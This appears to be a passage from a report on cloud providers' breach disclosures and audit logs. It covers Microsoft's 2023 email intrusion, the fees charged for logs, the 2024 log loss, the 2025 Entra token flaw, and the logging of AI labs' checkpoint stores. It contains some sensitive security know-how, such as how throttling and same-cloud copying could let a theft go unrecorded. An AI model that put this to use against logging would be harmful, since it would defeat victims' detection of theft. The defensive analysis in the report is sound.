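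The explanation was specific, and Microsoft said its technical investigation had concluded. Soon after publication, however, it realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after further questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft also withdrew other details. It now said that the software error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure system, rather than whether it contained the key. It also said that moving a dump out had been permitted in 2021, where the original post had called this standard practice.

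In the correction, Microsoft kept a broader version of the theory as its leading hypothesis. It still believed that mistakes by its staff had let the key leave the secure system, and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account. The Board reports that Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump no more likely than other explanations. Both positions can hold, since the key could have left the secure system in another way, but a customer can't learn from either what happened.

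Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its September post were "not material". The Board disagreed, and its reasoning is persuasive. A customer who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft had found the weakness and fixed it. If nobody knows how the intruders got the key, the weakness may still be there. The Board also could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys.

Better records might have shown how the key was stolen. The Board recommends that providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The 2016 key was still valid in 2023, so under this rule Microsoft would have had a record of every access to it since 2016. The logs would probably not have covered a copy of the key in a crash dump, because that copy would have been outside the secure system.

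### What the victims could investigate

The victims had to investigate with even less information. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft of data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. The department asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's findings so that it could make its own assessment, including of its bureaus. Microsoft shared only some of them, along with network addresses to search for. It also switched on the more detailed logging, but this recorded only activity from then on.

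Microsoft's early advice led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to wrongly suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads. The agency spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many devices as it could, but found nothing. The British victims also lacked the detailed mailbox log, so the agency struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

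### When and how the victims found out

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, because only it could search for the stolen key's signature across all its customers. The logs that customers received did not show which tokens were connected. The victims learned of the intrusion over several weeks, as the table shows.

| Date in 2023 | Who learned of the intrusion | From whom |
|---|---|---|
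| 15–16 June | State Department | Its own staff, who then told Microsoft |
| 19 June | The first British organisation | Microsoft |
| 23 June | Commerce Department | Microsoft |
| From about 4 July | Individuals, including 63 prominent people in Britain by 14 July | Microsoft |
| 11 July | The public | Microsoft |
| From late July | US account owners, starting with officials who had the most sensitive information | Mainly the FBI |

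Some of the delay was due to the investigation. Microsoft could not search for the key's other victims until 26 June, when it understood the method. But it also waited to contact CISA until it was more certain of the details. CISA contacted Microsoft first, and Microsoft confirmed that it had already seen CISA's attempt to reproduce the intrusion in a test account.

Microsoft's contracts and the law caused further delay by restricting what the company could tell the government about victims without their consent. At first, Microsoft could not give agencies the names of employees whose personal accounts the intruders had entered, and it suggested that the government get a warrant. The FBI received a list of affected US accounts on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. The next day, Microsoft publicly named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning the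 department first.

Some of the notices failed because they looked like attempts at fraud. Microsoft had sent text messages, emails to backup addresses and pop-up messages in its login app. Several victims told the FBI they had ignored the messages as spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email asking him to change his password and thought it looked suspicious. He changed the password without using the link in the email, but did not know that anyone had read his email until the FBI contacted him a month later. After hearing such reports, the FBI decided to make sure every account owner it had identified heard from the government.

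Bacon's caution was sensible, since fake security warnings are a common way to steal passwords. A provider can therefore send a notice on time, to the right address, and still leave the victim uninformed. Organisations are easier to reach because they usually have security staff and a contact at the provider. Many of the people affected here, however, had only a personal account.

### The Board's recommendations and Microsoft's response

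The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The report is dated 20 March 2024, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. Seven of its 25 recommendations deal directly with what a provider should tell others after a breach.

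On transparency, the Board recommends that providers:

- Report suspected attacks by foreign states on their own systems to the US government, even where no rule requires it.
- Tell customers and the government early on both what they know and what they do not know.
- Promptly correct significant errors in their statements.
- Publish every vulnerability in the public catalogue of software flaws, including those that customers need not fix themselves.

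The last of these would change an established practice. Providers often leave a flaw out of the catalogue if they can repair it without the customer's help. The missing check in Exchange Online was such a flaw. Customers who never hear of these flaws find it hard to judge how risky a provider is.

Speaking early about a breach increases the risk of being wrong. The British agency spent two days collecting devices because of early advice that was wrong, and in the September post Microsoft announced a cause it could not support. The Board says providers should state their uncertainty. If Microsoft had described the crash dump as one of several possibilities, its customers would have had less reason to assume that the cause had been found.

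The Board suggests notifying victims through a phone warning as recognisable as the "amber alerts" that US authorities send about missing children. It also asks providers to confirm that victims in serious cases have received the warning, and to tell them what to do next. It wants providers and the government to put victims in touch with the relevant agencies and with one another, so that they do not each repeat the same investigation.

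None of these seven recommendations would let a customer check the provider's account of a breach. Customers would learn more, and sooner, but most of it would still be the provider's conclusions.

Microsoft cooperated fully with the review. It said that by 3 July 2023 it had disabled the stolen key, replaced its other signing keys, corrected the token check and increased its monitoring of its identity systems. In November 2023 it announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee that programme directly and publish a plan with dates. It had little confidence that the company's existing efforts were enough, partly because Microsoft had disclosed another intrusion in January 2024. A group that the US government has linked to Russian intelligence had entered Microsoft's corporate email, and the company later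 found that the group had also reached source code.

### What became of the Board

The recommendations were not binding, and the Board did not last long enough to check whether they were followed. In January 2025, DHS ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the Board. The department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into US telephone networks, so the Microsoft review was its last completed review.

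A senior DHS official said in February 2025 that the department would restore the Board "at the right time", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the department had still not announced any new members by late November 2026. Some of the Board's critics did not want less scrutiny. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman who oversees the department's work, argued that the Board had no safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Board also had no power to demand documents, so its account of the Microsoft intrusion depended on Microsoft's willingness to answer.

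The Board gave CISA much of the follow-up work. Every year the agency was to check which recommended protections each major provider used and publish the results, naming any provider that refused to answer. CISA has since lost about a third of its staff. It was hiring again in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026).

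That month, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day. Microsoft said the cause was a software fault, not an attack, and published its own report. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, points out that no independent board existed to confirm or refute Microsoft's account. Two proposals in Congress would create a successor to the Board, and Senator Ed Markey's would give the new board the power to demand evidence. Hanson notes that both were still in committee, and that any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

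## The dispute over charging for audit logs

The State Department detected the 2023 email intrusion with a log that it had paid extra to see. US officials had argued with Microsoft over such charges since 2020, when the hack of the business software company SolarWinds came to light. The 2023 intrusion showed them the harm that could result from not having those logs, and the dispute became public within days.

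### What MailItemsAccessed records

MailItemsAccessed is one of thousands of event types in Purview Audit, Microsoft's audit log for its office and email services. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains that the mail system logs this event whenever any program retrieves mail, even if nobody reads the message.

The log has two kinds of entry. Webmail fetches messages one at a time, which Microsoft calls a bind, and the log identifies each message. Desktop Outlook copies whole folders, which Microsoft calls a sync, and the log identifies only the folder because a list of every message would be too long. If an intruder synced a folder, investigators therefore have to assume the intruder took all of it.

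Each entry also records the account, mailbox, network address and application identifier. A session number helps separate an intruder's activity from the real user's when both are using the same account.

Microsoft limits how many binds it logs. It combines binds that fall within two minutes of each other into one entry. If a mailbox still produces more than 1,000 entries in less than 24 hours, Microsoft stops logging binds there for the next 24 hours, so an intruder who opened enough mail could then read more without being recorded. Microsoft says fewer than 1% of mailboxes ever reach the limit, so CISA advises investigators to treat reaching it as a possible sign of misuse.

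### Who could see the log in June 2023

Microsoft sells its office services per user, in tiers. Large organisations mostly choose between E3 and the more expensive E5, and government bodies between the equivalent G3 and G5. In June 2023, E3 included the Standard version of the audit log and E5 included the Premium version. Only Premium included MailItemsAccessed, the record of someone reading individual items in a mailbox. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that customers on E3 and cheaper plans had no such record.

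In late June, Microsoft told a client of the security company Volexity that someone had broken into the email of an employee who worked on human rights. The client had an E3 licence. Volexity's team examined every record it could get of the employee's activity and found nothing. "We basically became a spectator at that point," Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

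It is not entirely clear whether the missing records existed. CISA says that Microsoft used MailItemsAccessed events to identify everyone the intruders had targeted, although few if any victims besides the State Department had the premium licence. Microsoft must therefore have had some version of these events for customers who could not see them. Yet when it switched on detailed logging for the Commerce Department, the log covered only activity from then on. Most likely, Microsoft kept the events in its internal systems and never wrote them to the audit logs of customers on the cheaper plans, including Adair's client.

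### The case against charging

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, compared Microsoft's pricing to "selling a car and then charging extra for seatbelts and airbags". CISA also said in its guidance on secure design that technology companies should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration", and repeated this in February 2024 when it announced the wider logs for federal agencies. Removing the need for configuration matters as much as removing the charge, because many customers never change a default setting.

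The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that some providers, including Microsoft until recently, sold detailed logs as part of a paid package, and wrote that this practice "should stop" across the industry. It argued that customers should get, at no extra charge, the records they need to detect an intrusion and measure its extent, but that many would still have to pay for tools to analyse them.

The Board also proposed a minimum standard for audit logs, which a task force led by CISA would define. Providers would log every access to a customer's business data, including their own access, let the customer see the entries at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. For a customer worried about theft from the provider's side, logs of the provider's access would be a bigger change than free logs of the customer's own users.

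Adair accepted that Microsoft wanted to make money from its premium product, but argued that Microsoft and its customers would all gain if more people could look for intruders. The 2023 intrusion supports his argument, since one department's licence and alert led Microsoft to 21 other organisations. Customers deciding whether to buy the log will consider its value to themselves but not the value of an early warning to everyone else, so fewer will buy it than would be best for all of them together.

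### The providers' case

In the first days of the dispute, Microsoft said only that it was "evaluating feedback" and was "open to other models", according to SC Media's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free*. Microsoft set out its view later that month in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, writing that logs do not prevent attacks but help to explain them afterwards. It said it had long given customers security logs and let them choose whether to store them with Microsoft or another company. Customers differ in where they want to keep their logs, how they analyse them and how long they need them, and they have to consider storage capacity and which tools to buy.

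Many organisations send their logs to a central monitoring system, which can become expensive as the volume grows. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* (2024), Casey Kahsen, a security specialist at Microsoft, warned federal agencies that the expanded logs could increase the data entering these systems up to tenfold, and told them to plan for it to avoid unexpected expenses. Kahsen added that Microsoft was releasing the logs in phases to monitor the load on its own systems. Google also cites volume as its reason for leaving most data-access logs off.

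These are good reasons to let customers switch a log off or send it elsewhere. They don't explain as well why Microsoft reserved the email log for buyers of its most expensive plan, many of whom wanted the plan's other features. Microsoft later extended the log to E3 customers at no extra charge, which suggests that it could afford the storage. Microsoft has a point about prevention when it objects to Wyden's seatbelt comparison, because a log, unlike a seatbelt, works only if someone watches it. But the State Department used this log to expose an ongoing intrusion.

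### What Microsoft changed

In the same July 2023 post, Microsoft promised to give Standard customers the detailed log of email access and more than 30 other types of record that it had reserved for Premium. It also promised to keep Standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the two sides had been working on the matter for over a year, so the talks had begun well before the intrusion. The intrusion probably hastened the outcome.

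| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Microsoft announces the wider logs |
| September 2023 | The roll-out begins |
| 17 October 2023 | Microsoft starts keeping new Standard records for 180 days; older ones still expire after 90 |
| February 2024 | The logs start to reach all US federal agencies that use Purview Audit, after a six-month pilot |
| May 2024 | All commercial customers worldwide have access |
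| June 2024 | The roll-out ends |
| January 2025 | CISA publishes its playbook, until then meant for federal agencies, for everyone |

The playbook describes what an investigator can learn from each new log, how to confirm that it is on and how to feed it into two common monitoring products, Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel. It also works through examples of hunting for an intruder. It suggests no thresholds for alerts, because normal activity differs too much between organisations.

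### What Microsoft's customers now get

The table shows how Microsoft divides its audit features, according to the playbook and to Microsoft's documentation as it stood in March 2026.

| Feature | What the customer needs |
|---|---|
| Log of access to email | E3 or above; on by default |
| Text of searches in email and in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service | E3 or above; off until the customer turns it on |
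| Records kept for 180 days | Standard |
| Email, file and identity-system records kept for a year | Premium |
| Records kept for ten years | Premium and a further licence for each user |
| Some details, such as the sensitivity label of an email that someone opened | Premium |
| About twice the capacity for exporting logs | Premium |

The search logs contain the words an intruder typed, which can reveal what the intruder was after. However, once a customer turns on the logs for email searches, Microsoft no longer manages which of the mailbox owner's actions are recorded, so any log types it adds later will not turn on automatically for the owner's activity.

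Smaller companies also have reason to check their settings. In January 2025, Microsoft's trial accounts and its Business Basic, Business Standard and Business Premium plans included access to the audit log, but auditing was off by default. Microsoft intended to change this default.

Premium remains expensive for a large workforce. Redress Compliance, a software-licensing consultancy, gives a list price of $12 per user per month for the Purview Suite, an E3 add-on that includes Premium audit. For 1,000 employees, that would be $144,000 a year. The consultancy says that only 5 to 20 per cent of staff in its projects needed Premium, which would reduce the bill to between $7,200 and $28,800. To save that money, a company has to guess whom an intruder will target. In 2023 it could have guessed that a spy would want senior officials' mail, but an ordinary employee's mailbox may be an easier way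 in.

### Files stored with Amazon and Google

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all log administrative actions by default. Microsoft now also logs access to email by default for E3 customers, but Amazon and Google don't log reads of stored files unless the customer asks. A lab that keeps checkpoints in Amazon's or Google's storage and has never changed the default settings would therefore have no log of which files an intruder read, much like Adair's client in June 2023.

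The lab can correct this more easily than Adair's client could, because it can turn on the log for the storage it cares about and pay by volume instead of moving every employee to a more expensive plan. But neither default meets the Board's proposed standard, under which the log would already be on and free.

That standard would also cost more for file storage than for email, because a person opens perhaps a few hundred messages a day, while a training job can read millions of files. A provider that logged every read for free would have to recover the cost elsewhere, partly from customers with nothing worth stealing.

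Before a lab signs with a specialist GPU cloud, it should ask whether the storage service can log individual reads and how long the company keeps the entries. If the service can't log reads, the lab will have to store its checkpoints elsewhere or record access with its own software.

### The cost of logging a checkpoint store

A rough calculation shows what a lab would pay. The quantities and prices here are assumptions, chosen to be round.

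Suppose each checkpoint is 2 terabytes in size and consists of 2,000 files of 1 gigabyte. The lab saves one every four hours, or 180 in a 30-day month. Jobs that resume the training, test the model or move it to other servers read each checkpoint in full 20 times. The number of file reads in a month is then:

180 × 20 × 2,000 = 7.2 million

If the provider charges $1 for every 100,000 log entries, the lab pays $72 a month. At one kilobyte per entry, each month's log takes up 7.2 gigabytes.

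The logging bill depends heavily on how the software fetches the files. Programs often download a large file in pieces, and each piece is a separate request with its own log entry. With pieces of 10 megabytes, every file needs 100 requests, so the lab ends up with 720 million entries, 720 gigabytes of logs and a bill of $7,200. Sending all those logs to a monitoring system would add to the cost. Renting 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour would cost $1.44 million over the same month, so even the larger logging bill is half a per cent of the rent. The lab can reduce the bill by not logging reads of the training data, which jobs read far more often and which may be worth much less to a thief.

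Now suppose a thief with a researcher's credentials downloads one complete checkpoint from outside the cloud.

| Question | With the read log on | With the read log off |
|---|---|---|
| Which files did the thief take? | All 2,000 appear by name | Unknown |
| When? | The time of each request | At best a period in which usage rose |
| Through which account? | The researcher's | Unknown |
| From where? | A network address | Unknown |
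| How much data? | 2 terabytes, from the file sizes | An estimate, if the increase stands out |

With the log off, the lab has to rely on its usage figures. Its own jobs read 7,200 terabytes in the month, and the theft adds 2, an increase of less than 0.03 per cent that nobody would notice. The lab is more likely to spot the theft if it looks only at data leaving the provider's network, since a lab that normally sends out little would see a jump. A thief could avoid causing that jump by first copying the files to another account in the same cloud.

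With the log on, the theft accounts for one entry in 3,600. A person reading the log would almost certainly miss it, but a simple rule might catch it. Almost all the other entries come from a few accounts used by automated jobs, so the lab could set an alert for any human account that reads a whole checkpoint. The State Department did something similar when it worked out which applications normally opened its mail.

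### Logs that nobody keeps or reads

Longer retention would have made little difference to the detection of the 2023 intrusion, which the State Department noticed about a month after Microsoft's published start date, well within the old 90-day limit. Retention mattered more when Microsoft suggested that customers look for signs of the group going back to April 2021. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft observed that, unless they had set up longer storage in advance, E3 customers could no longer see records from before June 2023, and E5 customers could not see any from before September 2022. Buying a better licence afterwards does not bring back older records, because Microsoft's ten-year retention covers only those created after the customer sets it up.

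Records of the same break-in can also expire at different times. In July 2023, an Office 365 log that showed failed sign-ins went back only seven days. With the right licence, an investigator who arrived in the second week could have seen which messages the intruder opened, but not how many passwords the intruder had tried.

CISA and the FBI have reminded US federal agencies that they must keep Microsoft's audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper long-term storage. That total of 30 months is about five times as long as Microsoft keeps the logs under Standard. Premium alone keeps them for at most a year. To match the federal rule, an organisation must export its logs and pay to store them, or buy a licence for ten-year retention for each user on top of Premium.

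Someone also has to confirm that the logs are still arriving, because intruders often switch logging off. The playbook contains commands for checking each mailbox's settings. Without such checks, an organisation may not discover that logs are missing until it needs them.

Reading the logs takes more effort than keeping them. CISA and the FBI urge organisations to put their logs into a system that security staff can search, and to learn what normal activity looks like. The State Department already knew its normal activity when the intruders arrived, and had a list of applications and a rule built from them. An E3 customer who received the log in 2024 got the same kind of entries, but not the department's list or rule. According to the playbook, investigators typically use MailItemsAccessed after removing an intruder, to establish what the intruder saw.

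Today's default log would still have been enough for Adair's client. Microsoft had warned the client, so it did not need to detect the breach itself, and it had an experienced investigator ready to look. Adair could have used the log to tell the client which messages the intruders had opened, provided the warning came within 180 days.

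## Records that were never written or were lost

Adair's client would have had the missing email records if it had bought a better licence. In two later cases at Microsoft, no licence would have helped. In September 2024, a software fault destroyed security logs before they reached customers. In July 2025, a researcher found a flaw that would have let an intruder read almost any organisation's user directory without creating a log entry there.

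### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

Microsoft's servers run programs called monitoring agents, which collect log entries, cache them locally and upload them to an internal logging platform. Some of these agents began to fail at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024), which quotes Microsoft's preliminary review.

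Microsoft had introduced the fault while fixing another problem in its log collection service. digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* reproduces the company's explanation. If an agent received a rapid series of new upload addresses while still sending data to an old one, parts of the program ended up waiting for each other, and uploads gradually stopped. The agent kept collecting entries and, once its cache was full, overwrote the oldest ones. Restarting the agent cleared the fault and let it upload what was still in the cache, but nobody could recover the overwritten entries.

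Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. By 19 September its engineers had a partial workaround, repeatedly restarting the agents or servers, and the company later rolled back the change. The gaps began and ended at different times, and Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists the dates Microsoft announced. Mitiga sells log storage, so it has an interest in stressing the harm.

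| Service | What was incomplete | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra, which signs users in | Sign-in and activity logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor, which gathers logs and passes them on | Diagnostic logs, and alerts based on them | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel, a security monitoring product | Security events and alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
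| Logic Apps, for automated workflows | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Trusted Signing, for signing software | Records of signatures | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform, for building business applications | Minor discrepancies in reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

The gap in Entra's records was probably the most serious, because many organisations also use Entra to sign staff in to other companies' software. Mitiga points out that a customer could have missed a successful password-guessing attack or an intruder's steps to gain more rights.

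Suppose a lab's storage log showed a researcher's account reading a checkpoint on 10 September. To check whether a thief had used the account, the lab would look for the matching sign-in and the address it came from. If it found no sign-in, it could not tell whether Microsoft had lost the entry or there had never been one, for instance because the thief had used a stolen token.

The fault also led Microsoft to undercharge Trusted Signing customers, apparently because it counts signatures using the same records. A customer therefore can't always use its bill as an independent check on its logs.

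### How customers heard about the gaps

Microsoft contacted customers through its Microsoft 365 Message Center, its Azure Service Health page or both, according to Ferreira's *Multiple Services*, a summary of Microsoft's review. *Multiple Services* (2024), an entry on cloudscout.one, a site that tracks Microsoft's notices, dates the Message Center notice to 3 October, four weeks after Microsoft detected the fault. Microsoft added its final review on 15 October. Microsoft classed the notice as a data privacy message, which only a Global Administrator (the account with the most rights) or someone with a special reader role can open. The analysts who worked with the logs every day may not have been able to read it.

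Business Insider's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024) made the loss public on 4 October. It reported that Microsoft's notice dated the fault from 2 to 19 September. Entra logs were incomplete for another two weeks, so an analyst who relied on those dates would have wrongly treated the later logs as complete.

Microsoft vice president John Sheehan said the company had notified all affected customers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been notified. Mitiga advises customers not to take the lack of a notice as a sign that they were unaffected, and to look for a drop in the volume of their stored logs.

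Looking for a drop in log entries works only if the entries are normally written. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not log some changes to an agent's settings, although Microsoft's documentation listed such changes as logged. The researchers noticed because they had made the changes themselves and could not find them in the log. Any customer can run the same test on the actions it cares about. For example, a lab could read a test file in its checkpoint store and see whether a log entry appears.

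### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In *One Token to rule them all*, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) describes a far larger gap. Microsoft's services use internal tokens, called Actor tokens, to act for a user when they communicate with each other. An old interface to Entra's directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. With a token from his own test organisation, Mollema could act as any user in another organisation, including its Global Administrators. He tried this only on organisations he was allowed to test, but he believes it would have worked on all others except probably those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for particular countries.

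What the affected customer could have seen depended on what the intruder did.

| Intruder's action | Record in the affected customer's logs |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the token | None |
| Reading users' details, groups, roles, security policies, applications' permissions or the keys to encrypted Windows disks | None |
| Changing any of these, for example by creating an administrator | Usually an audit entry under a real administrator's name |
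| Using the new rights to reach email, files or rented servers | The entries for the changes that opened the way, plus whatever the customer logs for those services |

The reads left no trace because the old interface did not log individual requests. Microsoft had begun to test such logging with a few customers, but Mollema knew of no customer that had it. Microsoft also did not log the issuing of Actor tokens, and any such log would have been in the intruder's organisation.

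An intruder could therefore have found out which people and programs had access to the checkpoints of a lab on Microsoft's cloud without being detected. Copying the checkpoints would have been harder to hide, because the intruder would probably have had to change someone's access rights first. The lab's log would usually show that change, though one of the lab's own administrators would appear to have made it.

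These entries did contain a clue, because they combined the administrator's user name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema and two fellow researchers wrote and published a search for this mismatch that customers could run. The search leaves out changes to groups, because Microsoft's own products use Actor tokens to make some of those changes in normal operation, so it would miss an intruder who changed only groups.

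### From the report to the public notice

Microsoft repaired the flaw quickly but took much longer to tell its customers. Most of these dates come from Mollema.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 17 July | Microsoft applies a fix worldwide |
| 23 July | Microsoft confirms that the problem is resolved |
| 6 August | Microsoft restricts who can obtain such tokens for the old interface |
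| 4 September | Microsoft publishes an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes his account and the search |
| 18 September | Microsoft corrects the severity score from 9.0 to 10.0, the maximum |

Microsoft published *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) on 4 September. The Cyber Safety Review Board had asked for this kind of disclosure, which covers flaws that customers need not fix themselves. Microsoft wrote that customers had nothing to do and that it was publishing the entry for transparency. SecurityWeek objected that the brief notice disguised a far greater threat.

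Customers had nothing to install, but some would have wanted to know whether anyone had used the flaw against them before July. The notice gave them nothing to search for, so they had to wait for Mollema's post. By then, a customer that kept its logs for 180 days could look back only to about 21 March 2025, and Mollema does not say when the flaw arose. In an alert the same month as the post, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) noted that the tokens left "little to no logging" and advised organisations to look for indirect signs, such as unusual administrative actions.

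### What "no evidence" tells a customer

There are three versions of Microsoft's position on whether anyone had abused the flaw. Mollema writes that Microsoft had not detected any abuse in its internal telemetry, the data it collects about its own systems. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack (2025), "We found no evidence of abuse of this vulnerability". In the catalogue entry, Microsoft entered "No" in the standard field for exploitation. The first two versions describe what Microsoft found when it searched, but the third is a claim that no abuse happened, which a search can support only if it would have detected the abuse.

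The value of such a search can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability of abuse as the customer saw it before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find abuse if there had been any. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that abuse took place although the search found nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose intruders used a flaw against 100 of a provider's 1,000 customers, so *p* is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and real flaws may be abused far less often or not at all. The provider searches all 1,000 customers' records and truthfully tells each customer whether it found anything.

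| Log | Chance of finding abuse (*d*) | Victims found | Customers told "no evidence" | Victims among them | Remaining risk for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95% | 95 | 905 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Partial | 50% | 50 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Absent | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If a provider with a complete log reports "no evidence" of abuse, the probability that the customer was a victim falls to about an eighteenth of what it was. If the log gives only a 50% chance of finding abuse, the probability falls by roughly half. If there is no log, the report doesn't change the probability, because the provider would have told every customer the same thing, whether or not they were a victim.

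A customer searching its own logs for reads of its Entra directory was in the bottom row. Changes to the directory usually did leave log entries, but before 17 September few customers would have recognised them as signs of abuse. Even if every event was logged, *d* can be low because the searcher doesn't know what abuse looks like or the provider has already deleted the entries.

The September 2024 gaps belong in the middle row, though it is hard to say where. The faulty agents overwrote their oldest entries first, so entries from one machine and one stretch of time would tend to disappear together. An intruder usually leaves several entries, but the chance of losing all of them could be close to the chance of losing one. If losses were independent and each of five entries had a one-in-two chance of being lost, all five would disappear only about 3 per cent of the time.

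Microsoft made a narrower claim about that incident, that the fault was "not related to any security compromise". That rules out an attack as the cause of the gaps, but an attack could still have happened during them. Business Insider added, in its own words rather than Microsoft's, that there was no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from the incident, but such evidence could have been among the lost entries.

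### The provider's reply

Microsoft based its statement about the Entra flaw on its internal telemetry, and a provider can fairly reply that the customer's logs are the wrong ones to judge by. Providers record a good deal that they never export, and Microsoft used such records to identify most victims of the 2023 email theft. It should have been able to search for use of the Entra flaw in a similar way, because a token from one organisation used on another's directory would stand out in any internal log that recorded both organisations. If Microsoft had such a log, every customer was in the top row, including those with no records of their own.

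The customer doesn't know whether Microsoft's telemetry covered these requests. If it thinks the telemetry was equally likely to be complete (*d* = 95%) or to contain nothing about them (*d* = 0), a finding of "no evidence" leaves a risk of 5.5 per cent, about the same as with a partial log. If the provider explained which records it had searched, the customer's estimate would either drop to 0.6 per cent or return to 10 per cent. Either would be more useful, and the explanation would take the provider little effort.

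Gallagher's statement to The Stack did not specify the records, the period they covered or whether they included reads. The period matters because some of the Microsoft logs used in the 2023 investigation went back only 30 days. If the same limit had applied here, a search on the day of Mollema's report would have reached back only to mid-June 2025.

Microsoft could also have tested its telemetry by searching for Mollema's own requests, because he had used the flaw to read data across his test organisations. If Microsoft could find those requests, it could probably have found an intruder's. Microsoft may have checked this, but Gallagher didn't mention it. Nothing Mollema or Microsoft has published suggests that anyone else used the flaw, and the statement may well be correct, but customers can't tell how well founded it is.

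A provider's internal telemetry can also fail at the same time as its customers' logs. The agents that failed in September 2024 were Microsoft's own and were uploading to its internal platform. Unless Microsoft had another source for the overwritten entries, it lost them too and could not have used them to check on customers' behalf.

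## Evidence that providers offer in place of inspection

Large providers do not normally let customers read their internal records to check a report of "no evidence" of a theft. Instead, they offer logs of what their staff do, a right to approve staff access beforehand, servers that staff cannot log in to, and signed statements from the hardware. All of this evidence comes from the provider or depends on the provider's equipment.

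### The case against letting tenants inspect

Providers' main argument against inspection is the privacy of other tenants. Zawoad, Dutta and Hasan (2013) point out in *SecLaaS*, a proposal for trustworthy cloud logs, that one server may store several customers' log entries together. A lab that searched the logs of the host running its training server could learn who else rented that machine and which addresses they contacted. The lab's competitors may rent from the same provider, and the lab is unlikely to want them to have the same access.

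Inspection would also create a new way in for a thief who had stolen an examiner's login.

These are good reasons not to let every tenant search the provider's systems, but weaker reasons to withhold records that concern only the customer's own data. Some providers now share some of those records.

### Logs of staff access

Access Transparency is a log of staff access that Google writes and the customer has to enable. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry lists the resource, the action, the time and the reason, along with the staff member's job category, employer and country, but not their name.

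Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* includes a sample entry in which a US-based engineer, while in Canada, reads a stored object to handle a numbered support case. A customer could check whether it had opened that case. If the job title in an entry is "Support Agent", an AI agent took the logged action and the entry gives no location.

Some entries don't show whether the person accessed customer data. One field gives the highest permission the person held, and Google warns that a permission to read data "is not confirmation that Customer Data was accessed". One of Google's reason codes covers reviews that include checking whether a security event has affected a customer's data, so a lab that saw several entries with that code might realise that Google was investigating something before Google told it.

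Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the access that leaves no entry:

- Access that the law forbids Google to reveal.
- Access by Google staff to whom the customer has itself given permission. The ordinary audit logs record this if the customer has enabled them.
- Work that does not target one customer's data, such as finding the average size of records in a database that several customers share.
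- Access to names only, such as those of buckets and virtual machines.
- Access by Google's standard automated systems and code.

The last exclusion matters most after a break-in at the provider. A thief who used a Google engineer's account and the normal support tools would presumably leave a log entry showing the engineer's job category and an invented reason, but one who took over an automated system might leave none. Google checks that such systems run only code that several people have reviewed, so the thief would first have to defeat that check. An empty log is therefore good evidence that no staff account read the data through the usual tools, but weak evidence that no intruder read it through an automated system.

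### Customer approval

Google's Access Approval makes staff wait for the customer's permission. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the customer receives an email or an automated message and approves or denies the request, which the service signs cryptographically. Google manages the signing key by default, but a customer can use its own, even one held outside Google's cloud, which would make it harder for anyone inside Google to fabricate an approval.

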